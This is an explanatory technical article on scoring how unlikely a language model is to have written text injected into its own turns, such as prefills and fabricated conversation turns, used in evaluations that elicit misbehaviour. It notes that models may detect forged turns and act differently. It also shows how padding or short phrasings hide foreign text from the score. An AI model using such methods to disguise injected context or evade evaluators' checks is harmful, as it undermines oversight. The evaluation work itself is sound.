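# Turning the token log-probabilities of injected text into one off-policy score

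## Injected text and the probability a model gives it

An off-policy score is a single number for how unlikely a language model was to have written a given piece of text itself. In many tests of language models, evaluators insert text into the model's side of a conversation, as though the model had written it, and then observe how the model continues. If the inserted text is nothing like what the model would have written, the response may reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour. Evaluators can measure this mismatch using the probability the model gives each token. Because a transcript can contain thousands of tokens, they must combine these probabilities into one score, and reasonable methods of doing so differ in which transcripts they identify as unnatural.

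### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

Language models process text as tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The chain rule of probability turns these step-by-step figures into a probability for a whole text. Write *c* for the context (the instructions, the user's messages, everything earlier in the conversation) and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the tokens that follow it. Then

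P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If a model writes a 200-token answer and gives each token a probability of about 0.74, the whole answer has a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁶. A tiny probability is therefore not by itself a sign that the model didn't write the text.

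Logarithms make such numbers manageable by turning the product into a sum. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it in its context, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, a token with probability 1/2 has 0.69, one with probability 1/10 has 2.3, and one with probability 1/1000 has 6.9. Most software returns the log-probability, which is the surprisal with its sign reversed.

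Together AI's documentation page *Log probabilities* shows a user asking the model Qwen3.5-9B for the top three things to do in New York. The answer opens with "New", at a log-probability of −0.396 (a probability of 0.67), and continues with " York", at a probability of about 0.999998. The two tokens have a total surprisal of 0.396 nats, nearly all of it from the first. If an evaluator changed " York" to " Orleans", the new token would have a surprisal of at least 13.1 nats, because all the alternatives to " York" share the remaining two millionths of probability.

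The chain rule applies to any text, whether or not the model generated it. An evaluator can give the model a finished text and read off, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Researchers call this teacher forcing, a term from model training, where the model also conditions on the true preceding tokens instead of its own guesses. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position depends only on itself and the positions before it, so one forward pass (a single run of the computation) yields the distributions for all positions at once. Generating the same text would take one pass per token. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, has a setting called prompt_logprobs that returns a log-probability for each input token, as an answer on the program's forum, *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, explains.

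Injected text has to be scored with its context included. "Helios" is a likely word after a question about the Greek name for the Sun, but an unlikely one without that question. The model also conditions on the foreign words that came earlier in the text, so much of the evidence that a text is foreign can be in its first few tokens. When a tax adviser's answer is written in pirate dialect, the first few words are very surprising, but by the eleventh the model has ten words of pirate dialect in its context and another one is much less surprising.

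### Prefills, and what counts as off-policy

Injected text is text in the model's own turns that the model did not generate in that conversation. A program that calls Anthropic's Claude models normally sends the earlier conversation with each request, including Claude's turns (Anthropic, *Create a Message*), so it can include turns that Claude never wrote. A prefill is injected text that opens a turn the model then continues. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Greek name for the Sun and gives three lettered options, and the caller starts the reply with "The best answer is (", which leaves the model little to add except a letter. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also uses "prefill" for tampered reasoning and fabricated past turns.

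*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit to a model's written reasoning on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before it, and off-policy otherwise. The distinction extends to any injected text, provided the evaluator states the model's sampling settings. The paper treats a sentence as off-policy even if the same model wrote it, when it did so in a different context. A sentence written by a person could be on-policy if the model might well have produced it.

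"Plausibly" has no exact threshold, so on-policy and off-policy are two ends of a scale, and any cutoff between them is a choice. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability above zero, so it could in principle write anything, but some tokens would appear far less often than others. A token with a surprisal of 5 nats is sampled about once in 150 tries at that position, and one with 14 nats about once in 1.2 million.

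Evaluators inject text to see whether a model will continue misconduct already under way in a transcript, or to bring out behaviour that rarely appears unprompted. The result matters to the extent that it carries over to situations the model would reach by itself. A model may detect that the forged turns are foreign and act on that, as Wang and colleagues worry. Even if it doesn't detect them, it may behave oddly because the context is unlike anything its own sampling would lead to. An off-policy score could help an evaluator discard the clumsiest forgeries or compare two ways of writing them. The score is less necessary for some tests, such as those where the threat is an attacker who can write prefills, because the attacker's text is then the realistic context, however low a probability the model gives it.

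### The general form of a score

Scores built from token probabilities share one form:

score = A(sᵢ for every i in S), where sᵢ = −ln q(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and the evaluator flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

*S* is the list of tokens to count. It might cover a whole transcript or only the injected part, with or without the formatting tokens that mark who is speaking. *q* is the probability distribution, either the model's raw output or the reshaped version that the software samples from at a given temperature (a setting that makes sampling more or less random).

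*A* is the aggregator, the rule that combines the surprisals. Adding them gives the summed surprisal, which by the chain rule equals minus the log-probability of the whole token sequence. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives the mean surprisal, whose exponential is perplexity, a well-known measure of how well a model predicts a text. Mean surprisals of 0.30 and 2.0 nats correspond to perplexities of 1.35 and 7.39. Taking the largest token surprisal gives the worst-token surprisal.

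The threshold τ has no natural value, and a value that suits one aggregator is not meaningful for another. Two evaluators can also both report "perplexity" while using different *S* and *q*.

*Perplexity*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes two ready-made scorers in Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework. perplexity() computes the surprisal (there called negative log-likelihood) of every token in the prompt. It is meant for benchmarks such as WikiText, which evaluate the model on the whole text. target_perplexity() scores only a target at the end of the text, given everything before it. In UK AISI's example, the input is "The capital of France is Paris" and the target is the last token.

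The second scorer needs the target's token count. It looks for a count in its own arguments, then in the sample's metadata. If it finds neither, it looks for the target text and counts the tokens. If that is missing too, it defaults to one token, which suits some multiple-choice tests. But with this default, an evaluator who forgets to set the count for a 200-token prefill would get a score for only the last token.

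target_perplexity() fits injected text better than perplexity(), which would also count the user's words, which the model wasn't expected to write. But target_perplexity() scores only the end of the text. To score a fabricated turn in the middle of a conversation, the evaluator has to either cut the transcript where that turn ends and score the shortened version, repeating this for each such turn, or collect the raw log-probabilities and pick out the ones for that turn by hand.

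Both scorers come with two metrics that summarise a whole dataset. One pools all the tokens, so longer samples weigh more. The other takes the geometric mean of the samples' perplexities, so each sample counts equally. For example, suppose a dataset contains a 10-token text with a mean surprisal of 2.0 nats and a 1,000-token text with a mean of 0.5. Pooling gives 520 nats over 1,010 tokens, a perplexity of 1.67. Averaging by sample gives a mean surprisal of 1.25, a perplexity of 3.49. Neither metric scores individual transcripts, so an evaluator who wants to flag them has to base the off-policy score on each sample's separate value.

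UK AISI also advises sending the raw text without a chat template, the fixed format that turns a list of messages into one token sequence, because role markers distort the figures. This advice is sound for WikiText but less clearly right for a conversation, where a chat model's own turns normally appear inside the template.

### Who can get the numbers

Few services return log-probabilities for text that the caller supplies. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists 25 providers that Inspect has built-in support for, and Inspect's prompt log-probability option works with two of them, vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker cloud service (when it runs vLLM). Anyone who can run a model's weights can score text with that model, using vLLM or other software. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* documents an option in TensorRT LLM that returns the model's raw outputs for the prompt, from which the caller can calculate the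 probabilities. Hugging Face's TGI server returns prompt log-probabilities if the operator launches it with the right flag, according to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*.

Outsiders can use closed models only through a company's interface. As of late 2026, the large American developers' interfaces return log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, if they return any, so outsiders can't get them for injected text.

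- OpenAI's feature covered only output tokens in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). Now OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability options whenever reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting, which rules the options out entirely. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it. On some earlier models the feature was erratic: in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities for the chosen tokens from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives.
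- Anthropic lists no log-probability parameter in *Create a Message*.
- xAI restricts the figures to output tokens and withdraws even those from grok-4.20 onwards. Its interface silently ignores the request, according to xAI's *Chat Completions*, so a script that asks for them will not get an error message.
- Google went back and forth. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on the company's cloud platform, for each chosen token and its top alternatives. Then J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported on Google's developer forum that newer models had stopped returning them while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply, apparently from Google staff, called this intended for the 3.X models. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* set the retirement of the 2.5 models for 16 October 2026.

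Injecting text has also become harder in some cases. Claude Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, rejects prefills with an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. For some accounts, Anthropic also rejects requests in which the caller has changed the messages before a block of Claude's reasoning but kept that block.

An outside evaluator of a closed model could score the text with an open-weight model as a stand-in, but the score would then measure how likely the text is under the stand-in. Together AI warns that log-probabilities are not directly comparable across model families, and a phrase that is likely under one model may be unlikely under another. In practice, off-policy scores are an option for people who work with open-weight models and for the developers of closed ones.

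### Five illustrative texts

The five texts below and their figures are invented. Each text is a candidate for the model's side of a conversation, and all the surprisals come from one model. The first text is an answer the model sampled, included as a reference point. The edited sample is that answer with one word, here a single token, replaced. The greedy answer consists of the most likely token at every step.

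| Text | Tokens | Mean surprisal (nats) | Summed surprisal (nats) | Worst-token surprisal (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model's own sample | 200 | 0.30 | 60 | 6 |
| Short handwritten line | 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 5 |
| Another model's transcript | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Own sample with one word replaced | 200 | 0.37 | 73.7 | 14 |
| Greedy answer | 200 | 0.08 | 16 | 0.9 |

The edit replaces a token whose surprisal is 0.3 nats with one whose surprisal is 14, so the sample's total rises from 60 to 60 − 0.3 + 14 = 73.7 nats. For simplicity, this calculation holds the other 199 surprisals fixed, though changing a token also shifts the probabilities of the tokens after it.

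## Adding the tokens up or averaging them

Summed surprisal measures how improbable an exact sequence of tokens is. Mean surprisal measures how improbable the sequence is per token.

Summing and averaging rank texts of the same length identically, because averaging divides every sum by the same number. But injected texts rarely have the same length. A prefill may be five words, and a fabricated conversation can run to thousands of tokens.

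### The five texts ranked both ways

| Rank | By summed surprisal (nats) | By mean surprisal (nats per token) |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Another model's transcript (1,000) | Short handwritten line (2.0) |
| 2 | Own sample with one word replaced (73.7) | Another model's transcript (0.50) |
| 3 | The model's own sample (60) | Own sample with one word replaced (0.37) |
| 4 | Short handwritten line (20) | The model's own sample (0.30) |
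| 5 | Greedy answer (16) | Greedy answer (0.08) |

The sum is the log-probability of the exact text. A model that sampled its reply repeatedly would open with the handwritten line about once in 485 million tries (e²⁰) and would repeat its own 200-token answer about once in 10²⁶ tries. So the left-hand column is correct, but only in the sense that this particular line is more probable than that particular answer.

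The total is still a poor guide to which of the two the model would plausibly have written, because almost any 200-token answer has a tiny probability. It is fairer to compare the handwritten line with a typical 10-token opening from the same model, which would total about 3 nats, a probability of 1 in 20. The handwritten line is 24 million times less likely than such an opening.

Averaging removes most of this effect. The handwritten line now ranks first, with a perplexity of 7.39, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens at every step. All three texts that contain foreign tokens now rank above the genuine sample, though the edited one does so by only 0.07 nats.

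The greedy answer comes last in both columns. If only high scores count as unnatural, the score can't flag text for being too predictable. Detecting such text requires a comparison with the model's entropy.

### A threshold on the sum sorts texts by length

Suppose a model's own samples average 0.30 nats of surprisal per token, with a variance of 0.5 across tokens, and that the tokens are independent. The summed surprisal of an *n*-token sample then has a mean of 0.30*n* and a standard deviation of √(0.5*n*).

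Suppose an evaluator flags every text whose total surprisal exceeds 100 nats. Genuine samples of 280 tokens average 84 nats in total, with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the evaluator flags about 9% of them. At 400 tokens the average total is 120 nats, and it flags about 92%. At 2,000 tokens the average total is 600 nats, and it flags practically all of them. Handwritten text at 2.0 nats per token passes if it is under 50 tokens long.

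Raising the threshold to 700 nats would let nearly all genuine 2,000-token samples through, but it would miss handwritten text shorter than 350 tokens.

A fixed threshold on the sum is reasonable when the texts are all about the same length, for instance when an evaluator is choosing among twenty phrasings of a one-sentence prefill. Even then, an evaluator who keeps picking the lowest sum will tend to choose the shortest phrasing, because surprisal is never negative and so deleting tokens from the end of a text can't raise its sum.

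The mean has the opposite weakness, because predictable padding lowers it. If the evaluator follows the handwritten line with 90 tokens of boilerplate at 0.05 nats each, the total rises to 24.5 nats but the mean drops to 0.245, below the mean for the model's own sample.

### A threshold on the mean has a length problem too

Averaging fixes the centre of the distribution at 0.30 for genuine samples of any length. It doesn't fix the spread. The standard deviation of the mean is √(0.5/*n*), so short samples scatter widely and long ones hardly at all. Here is what that does to a cut at 0.45 nats per token:

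| Tokens | Standard deviation of the mean | Distance from 0.30 to the cut | Genuine samples flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.67 standard deviations | about 25% |
| 200 | 0.050 | 3 standard deviations | about 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 9.5 standard deviations | practically none |

The percentages assume a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation at 10 tokens because most surprisals are near zero and a few are large. A crude example is a model that is certain of the next token at 84.6% of positions and picks evenly among seven tokens at the rest. Its surprisals have almost exactly the mean and variance given above. A 10-token sample crosses the cut only if it contains at least three of the uncertain positions, which happens 19% of the time, compared with 25% under the normal approximation.

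The assumption that tokens are independent is also doubtful, because an unusual topic or odd phrase can raise the surprisal of a whole run of tokens. If 2,000 tokens carried only as much independent information as 200, the cutoff would be 3 standard deviations from the mean instead of 9.5. The false-positive rate would still fall with length, but more slowly.

The fixed cut also makes no use of the extra evidence in a long text. A foreign text of 2,000 tokens with a mean of 0.40 lies 6.3 standard deviations above the genuine average, yet it passes. An evaluator can instead use a threshold that tightens with length, such as 0.30 + 3√(0.5/*n*), which gives 0.97 at 10 tokens, 0.45 at 200 and 0.35 at 2,000. This would flag the handwritten line and the other model's transcript but pass the edited sample. To set the threshold, the evaluator must estimate the average and variance reasonably well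 from the model's own samples.

### A foreign sentence in a long natural transcript

Averaging also hides short foreign passages. Suppose an evaluator places the 10-token handwritten line, with its 20 nats, inside a text that the model otherwise wrote itself at 0.30 nats per token:

| Tokens in the whole text | Mean surprisal | Standard deviations above the genuine average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 (the line alone) | 2.00 | 7.6 |
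| 50 | 0.64 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 0.385 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.309 | 0.5 |

Once the whole text is longer than about 113 tokens, the mean drops below the 0.45 threshold. By 2,000 tokens, the injected line's effect on the mean is too small to distinguish from normal variation between samples. Using the sum instead doesn't help, because the line adds only 17 nats more than the tokens it displaced, while the sum of a 2,000-token sample normally varies by 32 nats.

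Narrowing *S*, the list of tokens to count, does help. If the evaluator knows where the injected sentence begins and ends, scoring only those tokens restores the 2.0. Leaving out formatting tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly also helps, because they pull down the mean of any text they are counted with. If the evaluator doesn't know where the injected text is, they could compute the mean over a sliding window of, say, 20 tokens and report the highest value. This maximum will be higher for long texts because they contain more windows, so its threshold would again have to depend on length.

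### Mean surprisal as a ranking of sources

Researchers have used the mean to compare texts from different authors under one model. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on mathematics problems that it almost always got wrong. They gave the model one of its failed solutions and a correct reference solution, and told it to find the first mistake and write a single replacement step. They cut the failed solution just before the mistake, inserted the replacement and let the model continue.

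The replacement step counts as injected text because the model wrote it in a separate context where it could see the answer. On 334 hard problems, continuing from the replacement instead of the original mistaken step raised the share of correct continuations from 0.07% to 1.56%. The number of problems with at least one correct continuation in 32 tries rose from 29 to 80.

The next step was to fine-tune the model on such repaired solutions, and Yang and colleagues compared them with other training texts by average negative log-likelihood under the original model, which is mean surprisal. From the most natural to the least natural, the order was:

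- the model's own solutions with a replaced step
- whole solutions that the model rewrote with the reference in view
- outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model
- reference solutions by people or by Gemini 2.5 Pro

The order makes sense, since text from the same model scores as more natural than text from a different one, and a local repair scores as more natural than a full rewrite. But repaired solutions probably rank first partly because of dilution. A repaired solution is everything the model wrote before its mistake plus one new step, and over 60% of first mistakes came after the 50th step. If the average runs over all of those tokens, it mostly measures the model's own prose, and the inserted step could be much less natural than the figure implies. A separate mean for the inserted steps would show whether it is.

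Summing would have been useless for this comparison, because a long chain of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 could score higher than a short human proof just by being longer.

After fine-tuning, the models' performance on both training and test problems closely followed the same order, and the models trained on the most natural text performed best. Yang and colleagues caution that the link is not necessarily causal. They also kept only replacement steps from which the model reached a correct answer at least once, so the repaired solutions may have been better training data for reasons unrelated to their surprisal.

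### The same argument in reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have argued over whether to divide by length. In this training, the model writes answers, a checker rewards the correct ones, and the software adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. Generating answers is slow, so trainers reuse each batch for several adjustments. By the later adjustments, the model differs from the version that wrote the answers, so the batch is slightly off-policy.

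The usual correction compares the two versions. Write μ for the version that wrote an answer of *T* tokens and π for the current one. Then

ρₜ = π(yₜ | earlier tokens) / μ(yₜ | earlier tokens)

W = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

and the trainer gives the answer a weight of *W*, known as its importance weight. Its logarithm is the summed surprisal under μ minus the summed surprisal under π. This is a ratio between two policies and not a raw likelihood, and the difference matters for length. If the two versions agree, every ρ is 1 and ln *W* is 0 however long the answer is. A raw sum keeps growing even for text that is perfectly natural.

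*W* is exactly the right weight in theory, but it varies enormously in practice. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives its variance for independent tokens. If the two versions differ at every position by a chi-squared divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) of just 0.001, the variance of *W* is 1.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. With variance that high, a few answers would dominate each adjustment.

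GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore replaces *W* with its *T*-th root:

W^(1/T) = exp((ln ρ₁ + … + ln ρ_T) / T)

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, and the logarithm of this mean is the difference between two mean surprisals. GSPO clips the mean, which limits adjustments once the value leaves a set range.

### The objection to normalising

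*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the root discards information. If two answers of different lengths, T₁ and T₂ tokens, have the same average log-ratio *r*, GSPO gives both the weight e^r, whereas their true weights are e^(T₁r) and e^(T₂r). With *r* = −0.01, both answers get a weight of 0.99, but the true weight is 0.37 if the answer has 100 tokens and about two billionths if it has 2,000.

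They add that as answers get longer, the normalised weight approaches a constant that no longer depends on the particular answer. The off-policy correction therefore fades out for long answers, where the most mismatch can build up.

VESPO, their alternative, keeps the full *W* and passes it through a smooth function that shrinks extreme values:

φ(W) = W^a × exp(b(1 − W))

with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 for answers that did better than average. To test normalisation directly, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with three versions of the method. The version with the full *W* was stable. Taking the √*T*-th root caused periodic spikes in the size of the adjustments, and taking the *T*-th root made training collapse at around step 350. Their explanation is that normalising lets long answers dominate each batch, which pushes the model towards still longer answers.

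A simpler reason may be that normalised ratios are so close to 1 that φ barely changes them. For the 2,000-token answer above, φ gives practically zero without normalisation and 1.01 with it, so the *T*-th-root version probably had almost no off-policy correction during training. If so, the experiment would be a reason not to put a normalised ratio into this formula, but weaker evidence about normalised ratios in general. The headline comparison with GSPO (average scores of 70.0% against 59.1% on four mathematics benchmarks) changes the clipping as well as the normalisation.

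Like VESPO, *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) keeps the full *W*, and it objects that GSPO's exponent depends on the length of the answer. It also acknowledges that GSPO trains more stably than GRPO, an earlier method that treats each token's ratio separately.

### The case for normalising

The argument for averaging is about variance. Zhang and colleagues accept that GSPO's ratio is biased as a correction but credit it with better numerical stability. Their own method instead keeps the running product of ratios up to each token. If tokens are independent, the variance of the summed log-ratio after *t* tokens is *t*σ², where σ² is the variance for a single token, so a fixed range would rarely clip early tokens and often clip late ones. They therefore widen the permitted range, in logarithms, in proportion to √*t*. This is equivalent to the tightening threshold on the mean, because a threshold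 proportional to 1/√*n* on the average of *n* tokens is proportional to √*n* on their sum.

*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for the geometric mean because it resists outliers. GRPO takes an arithmetic mean over tokens, which one extreme ratio can dominate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's method, GMPO, averaged 63.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 59.3% with GRPO. GMPO also limits each token's log-ratio to between −0.4 and 0.4 before averaging, a wider range than GRPO's, so the improvement may not come entirely from the geometric mean.

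The point about outliers also applies to surprisal. Mean surprisal is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the inverse token probabilities, so the 14-nat token in the edited sample shifts it by only 0.07. If the evaluator had taken the arithmetic mean of the inverse probabilities instead, that token would have added about 6,000 to the result. Zhao and colleagues value the geometric mean because a single outlier token barely affects it, but that is a drawback for an evaluator looking for a single replaced word.

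### Filters with very different thresholds

verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, offers both options as filters that discard off-policy answers. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, makes the case for averaging with what the document calls the "Length Trap". If the ratio averages 1.1 per token, the product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and 13,780 after 100. A filter on the product keeps the short answer and throws out the long one, although the mismatch per token is the same. Over time, Li warns, the model would learn mostly from short, shallow answers.

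The direction of that example is a little unusual. For text that μ wrote, the expected log-ratio at each token is zero or negative (by Jensen's inequality), so long answers should drift towards very small products more often than very large ones. Chen and colleagues describe long correct answers sliding to the low end of the scale as the model changes, where a filter with a lower bound still discards them.

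The library's usage guide, *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), gives example bounds of 0.5 and 2.0 for the filter on the product, and typical bounds of 0.999 and 1.001 for the filter on the geometric mean. At about 693 tokens, both filters allow the same total drift, a factor of 2 in either direction. For shorter answers the filter on the mean is stricter, and it rejects a 100-token answer if the product falls below roughly 0.90 or rises above roughly 1.11. For longer answers the filter on the product is stricter, and the filter on the mean would accept a 10,000-token answer with a product of over 20,000. At these bounds the filter on the mean would also reject both answers in Li's example, because 1.1 is a hundred times further from 1 than the bounds permit.

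Log-ratios can cancel when averaged. An answer in which half the tokens have a log-ratio of +0.1 and half have −0.1 gets a geometric mean of exactly 1, as though nothing had changed. Li offers another filter that averages ρ − ln ρ − 1, which is zero when ρ is 1 and positive otherwise. For this answer it gives 0.005, within the typical range of thresholds (0.001 to 0.01). Surprisals are never negative, so they can't cancel in this way. (verl can also filter on the largest single-token deviation, which is closer to a worst-token score.)

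Li recommends filtering by the product for short chat answers and by the mean for long reasoning and agent transcripts. Li also recommends the product when the mismatch is severe, as with old data. A long transcript from another model is severely mismatched too, so this advice doesn't settle which filter to use for injected text.

Some of the dispute doesn't apply to injected text. Any normalised version of an importance weight is wrong by definition because the weight has a correct value, *W*, but an off-policy score has no correct value. An evaluator also usually can't compute a ratio, because there is no μ for a line that a person typed.

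The loss that Shen and colleagues prove does matter to evaluators, though, because averaging discards the text's length. A mean of 2.0 nats gets the same score over 10 tokens as over 2,000, but it is 7.6 standard deviations above the average for the model's own text at 10 tokens and more than 100 above it at 2,000. They also object that normalised weights settle to a constant, but this helps evaluators. The mean settles near 0.30 for the model's own text and at a different value for another author's, so longer texts are easier to tell apart.

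### Dividing by something else

Nothing obliges an evaluator to divide by exactly *n* or not at all. A more general score is the summed surprisal divided by *n*^α. Setting α to 0 gives the sum and setting it to 1 gives the mean. Machine-translation systems have used exponents in between to stop their search from favouring short translations. At α = 0.5 the five texts score as follows:

| Text | Summed surprisal / √n |
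|---|---:|
| Another model's transcript | 22.4 |
| Short handwritten line | 6.3 |
| Own sample with one word replaced | 5.2 |
| The model's own sample | 4.2 |
| Greedy answer | 1.1 |

This ranking seems to combine the strengths of the other two, with the two wholly foreign texts clearly on top. Any exponent between about 0.44 and 0.74 gives the same order, but that order depends on the lengths of the texts in this set. A genuine 2,000-token sample at 0.30 nats per token would score 13.4, more than twice the handwritten line's score. Dividing by √*n* suits quantities centered near zero, such as the log-ratios Zhang and colleagues use. Raw surprisals are centered near 0.30, so the evaluator would first have to subtract what the model's own text would score.

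Another choice is to divide the total by the number of bytes in the text. Token counts depend on the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and each model family has its own. Suppose the handwritten line is 45 bytes long and two models each assign it a total of 20 nats. The model that splits it into 10 tokens gives it 2.0 nats per token, while one that splits it into 15 gives it 1.33. The line would look more natural under the second model only because it was split into more tokens. Both models give it 0.44 nats per byte.

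This makes per-byte figures the better choice for comparing models. With a single model they matter less, and they can distort comparisons between languages. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so Chinese text has more bytes to divide by and will tend to score lower than its content warrants.

Length is also not the only thing that drives surprisal up. Rare words do too, even when they are exactly the right words. Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin met this problem when they compared language-model scores with people's ratings of how acceptable sentences sound. One of the scores they tested, SLOR (the syntactic log-odds ratio), corrects for both:

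SLOR = (ln P_model(text) − ln P_unigram(text)) / n

P_unigram is the probability the text would have if someone drew each word separately, according to how common it is. SLOR is the mean surprisal from word frequency alone minus the mean surprisal under the model. Better sentences have higher SLOR, so it runs in the opposite direction to an off-policy score. For example, a plain sentence might have a mean surprisal of 2.0 under the model and 7.0 from word frequency, while a sentence full of chemical names has 3.0 and 9.0. The chemical sentence is less natural by mean surprisal under the model, but its SLOR is higher, at 6.0 against 5.0, because the context did more to make its rare words predictable.

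This correction can be too strong for injected text. A person can write an acceptable sentence that the model would almost never produce. If the model habitually writes "use" and the forged turn contains "utilise", the rarer word is evidence that someone else wrote the turn, but SLOR removes part of that evidence by adjusting for the word's rarity.

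## Scoring by the least likely token

The worst-token surprisal of a text is the largest surprisal of any token the evaluator counts:

score = max sᵢ over every i in S

This score suits texts that are natural except in one place. The edited sample's 14-nat word hardly stands out in the total or the mean, but the next most surprising token has a surprisal of only 6 nats, so the edit is easy to detect from the maximum alone.

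The edited sample ranks first by least likely token (14 nats), followed by the other model's transcript (9), the model's own sample (6), the handwritten line (5) and the greedy answer (0.9). The model's own sample now ranks above the handwritten line because every token in that line is somewhat unlikely, but none is as unlikely as the least likely token in the sample.

### Names, numbers and typos

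Some positions in ordinary text have no likely token. If a model makes up an invoice number by picking evenly among 1,000 three-digit tokens, its choice has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. If it picks a character's surname evenly from 5,000, the surprisal is 8.5 nats. Either token could set the score for the whole text, even though neither is a sign of forgery. Usually only the first mention has such high surprisal, because the model can copy the name or number from its context afterwards.

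A model that almost never misspells "receive" gives "recieve" a very low probability, so a typo can produce a high off-policy score. The score rightly suggests that someone else probably typed the word, but the misspelling doesn't help an evaluator determine whether the model would have sent a threatening email.

The evaluator can at least look up the token that set the score, decide whether it matters, correct it if it's a slip, and score the text again.

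### The maximum grows with length

This score is the maximum surprisal of any token in the text, so adding tokens can raise it but can't lower it. Boilerplate therefore can't hide a foreign word the way it can when surprisal is averaged, but long genuine texts tend to score higher than short ones.

For a rough idea of the size of this effect, assume that the model's surprisal is zero at 70% of positions and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat at the other 30%. The overall mean is then 0.30 and the variance 0.51, practically the same as the figures used above for thresholds on the mean. A token reaches *s* nats with probability 0.3e⁻ˢ. If tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tokens reaches *s* is

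1 − (1 − 0.3e⁻ˢ)ⁿ

| Tokens | Median worst-token surprisal (nats) | Level that 1% of genuine samples reach (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| 2,000 | 6.8 | 11.0 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 nats to the score, so a fixed threshold of 8.7 would flag 1% of genuine 200-token answers but nearly 10% of genuine 2,000-token ones.

The formula also makes the comparison of the five texts fairer by accounting for length. About 14% of genuine 200-token samples would contain a token of 6 nats or more, so the model's own sample is unremarkable. Only 2% of genuine 10-token samples would reach the 5 nats in the handwritten line, and 7% of genuine 2,000-token samples would reach the 9 nats in the other model's text. For the edited sample, the figure is about 1 in 20,000. The handwritten line therefore ranks above the genuine sample again.

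### A limit that holds for any model

The exponential tail is an assumption. A much weaker limit holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the model samples at temperature 1 from a vocabulary of *V* tokens and the evaluator scores with the same probabilities.

A token has a surprisal of *s* or more exactly when its probability is e⁻ˢ or less. At most *V* tokens can meet that condition at any position, so the chance of sampling one of them is at most

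V × e⁻ˢ

This holds in every context. Over *N* tokens, the chance that at least one reaches *s* is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

P(worst-token surprisal ≥ s) ≤ N × V × e⁻ˢ

The tokens don't have to be independent. To guarantee a false-positive rate of 1%, the evaluator sets the right-hand side to 0.01 and solves for *s*, which gives ln(100NV). With *V* = 128,000 and *N* = 200, that is about 21.7 nats.

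The edited word, at 14 nats, is far below this. The right-hand side is then 21, which is uninformative as an upper bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Even for a single token, the bound is 10.6%.

This is consistent with the earlier figure that a 14-nat token comes up about once in 1.2 million tries, because that figure is the chance of sampling one particular token, and a model can have tens of thousands of equally unlikely tokens. If 50,000 tokens each had a surprisal of 14 nats at some position, the model would sample one of them there about 4% of the time.

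Real models probably put much less of their probability on such tokens, but the bound can't show how much less. The evaluator has to measure it, by letting the model write several hundred answers of similar length and counting how many reach 14 nats. If none of 300 independent answers does, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. (Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens change the calculation, because a discarded token has probability zero and infinite surprisal.)

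### Quantiles, tail averages and windows

Less extreme versions of the score look at more than one token.

The 99th percentile of the token surprisals hardly depends on text length. Under the exponential assumption, it settles near 3.4 nats for genuine text. But in a 200-token text, roughly the top two tokens don't affect it, so it misses a one-word edit. In a 2,000-token text, an injected passage would need around 20 very surprising tokens to raise it much.

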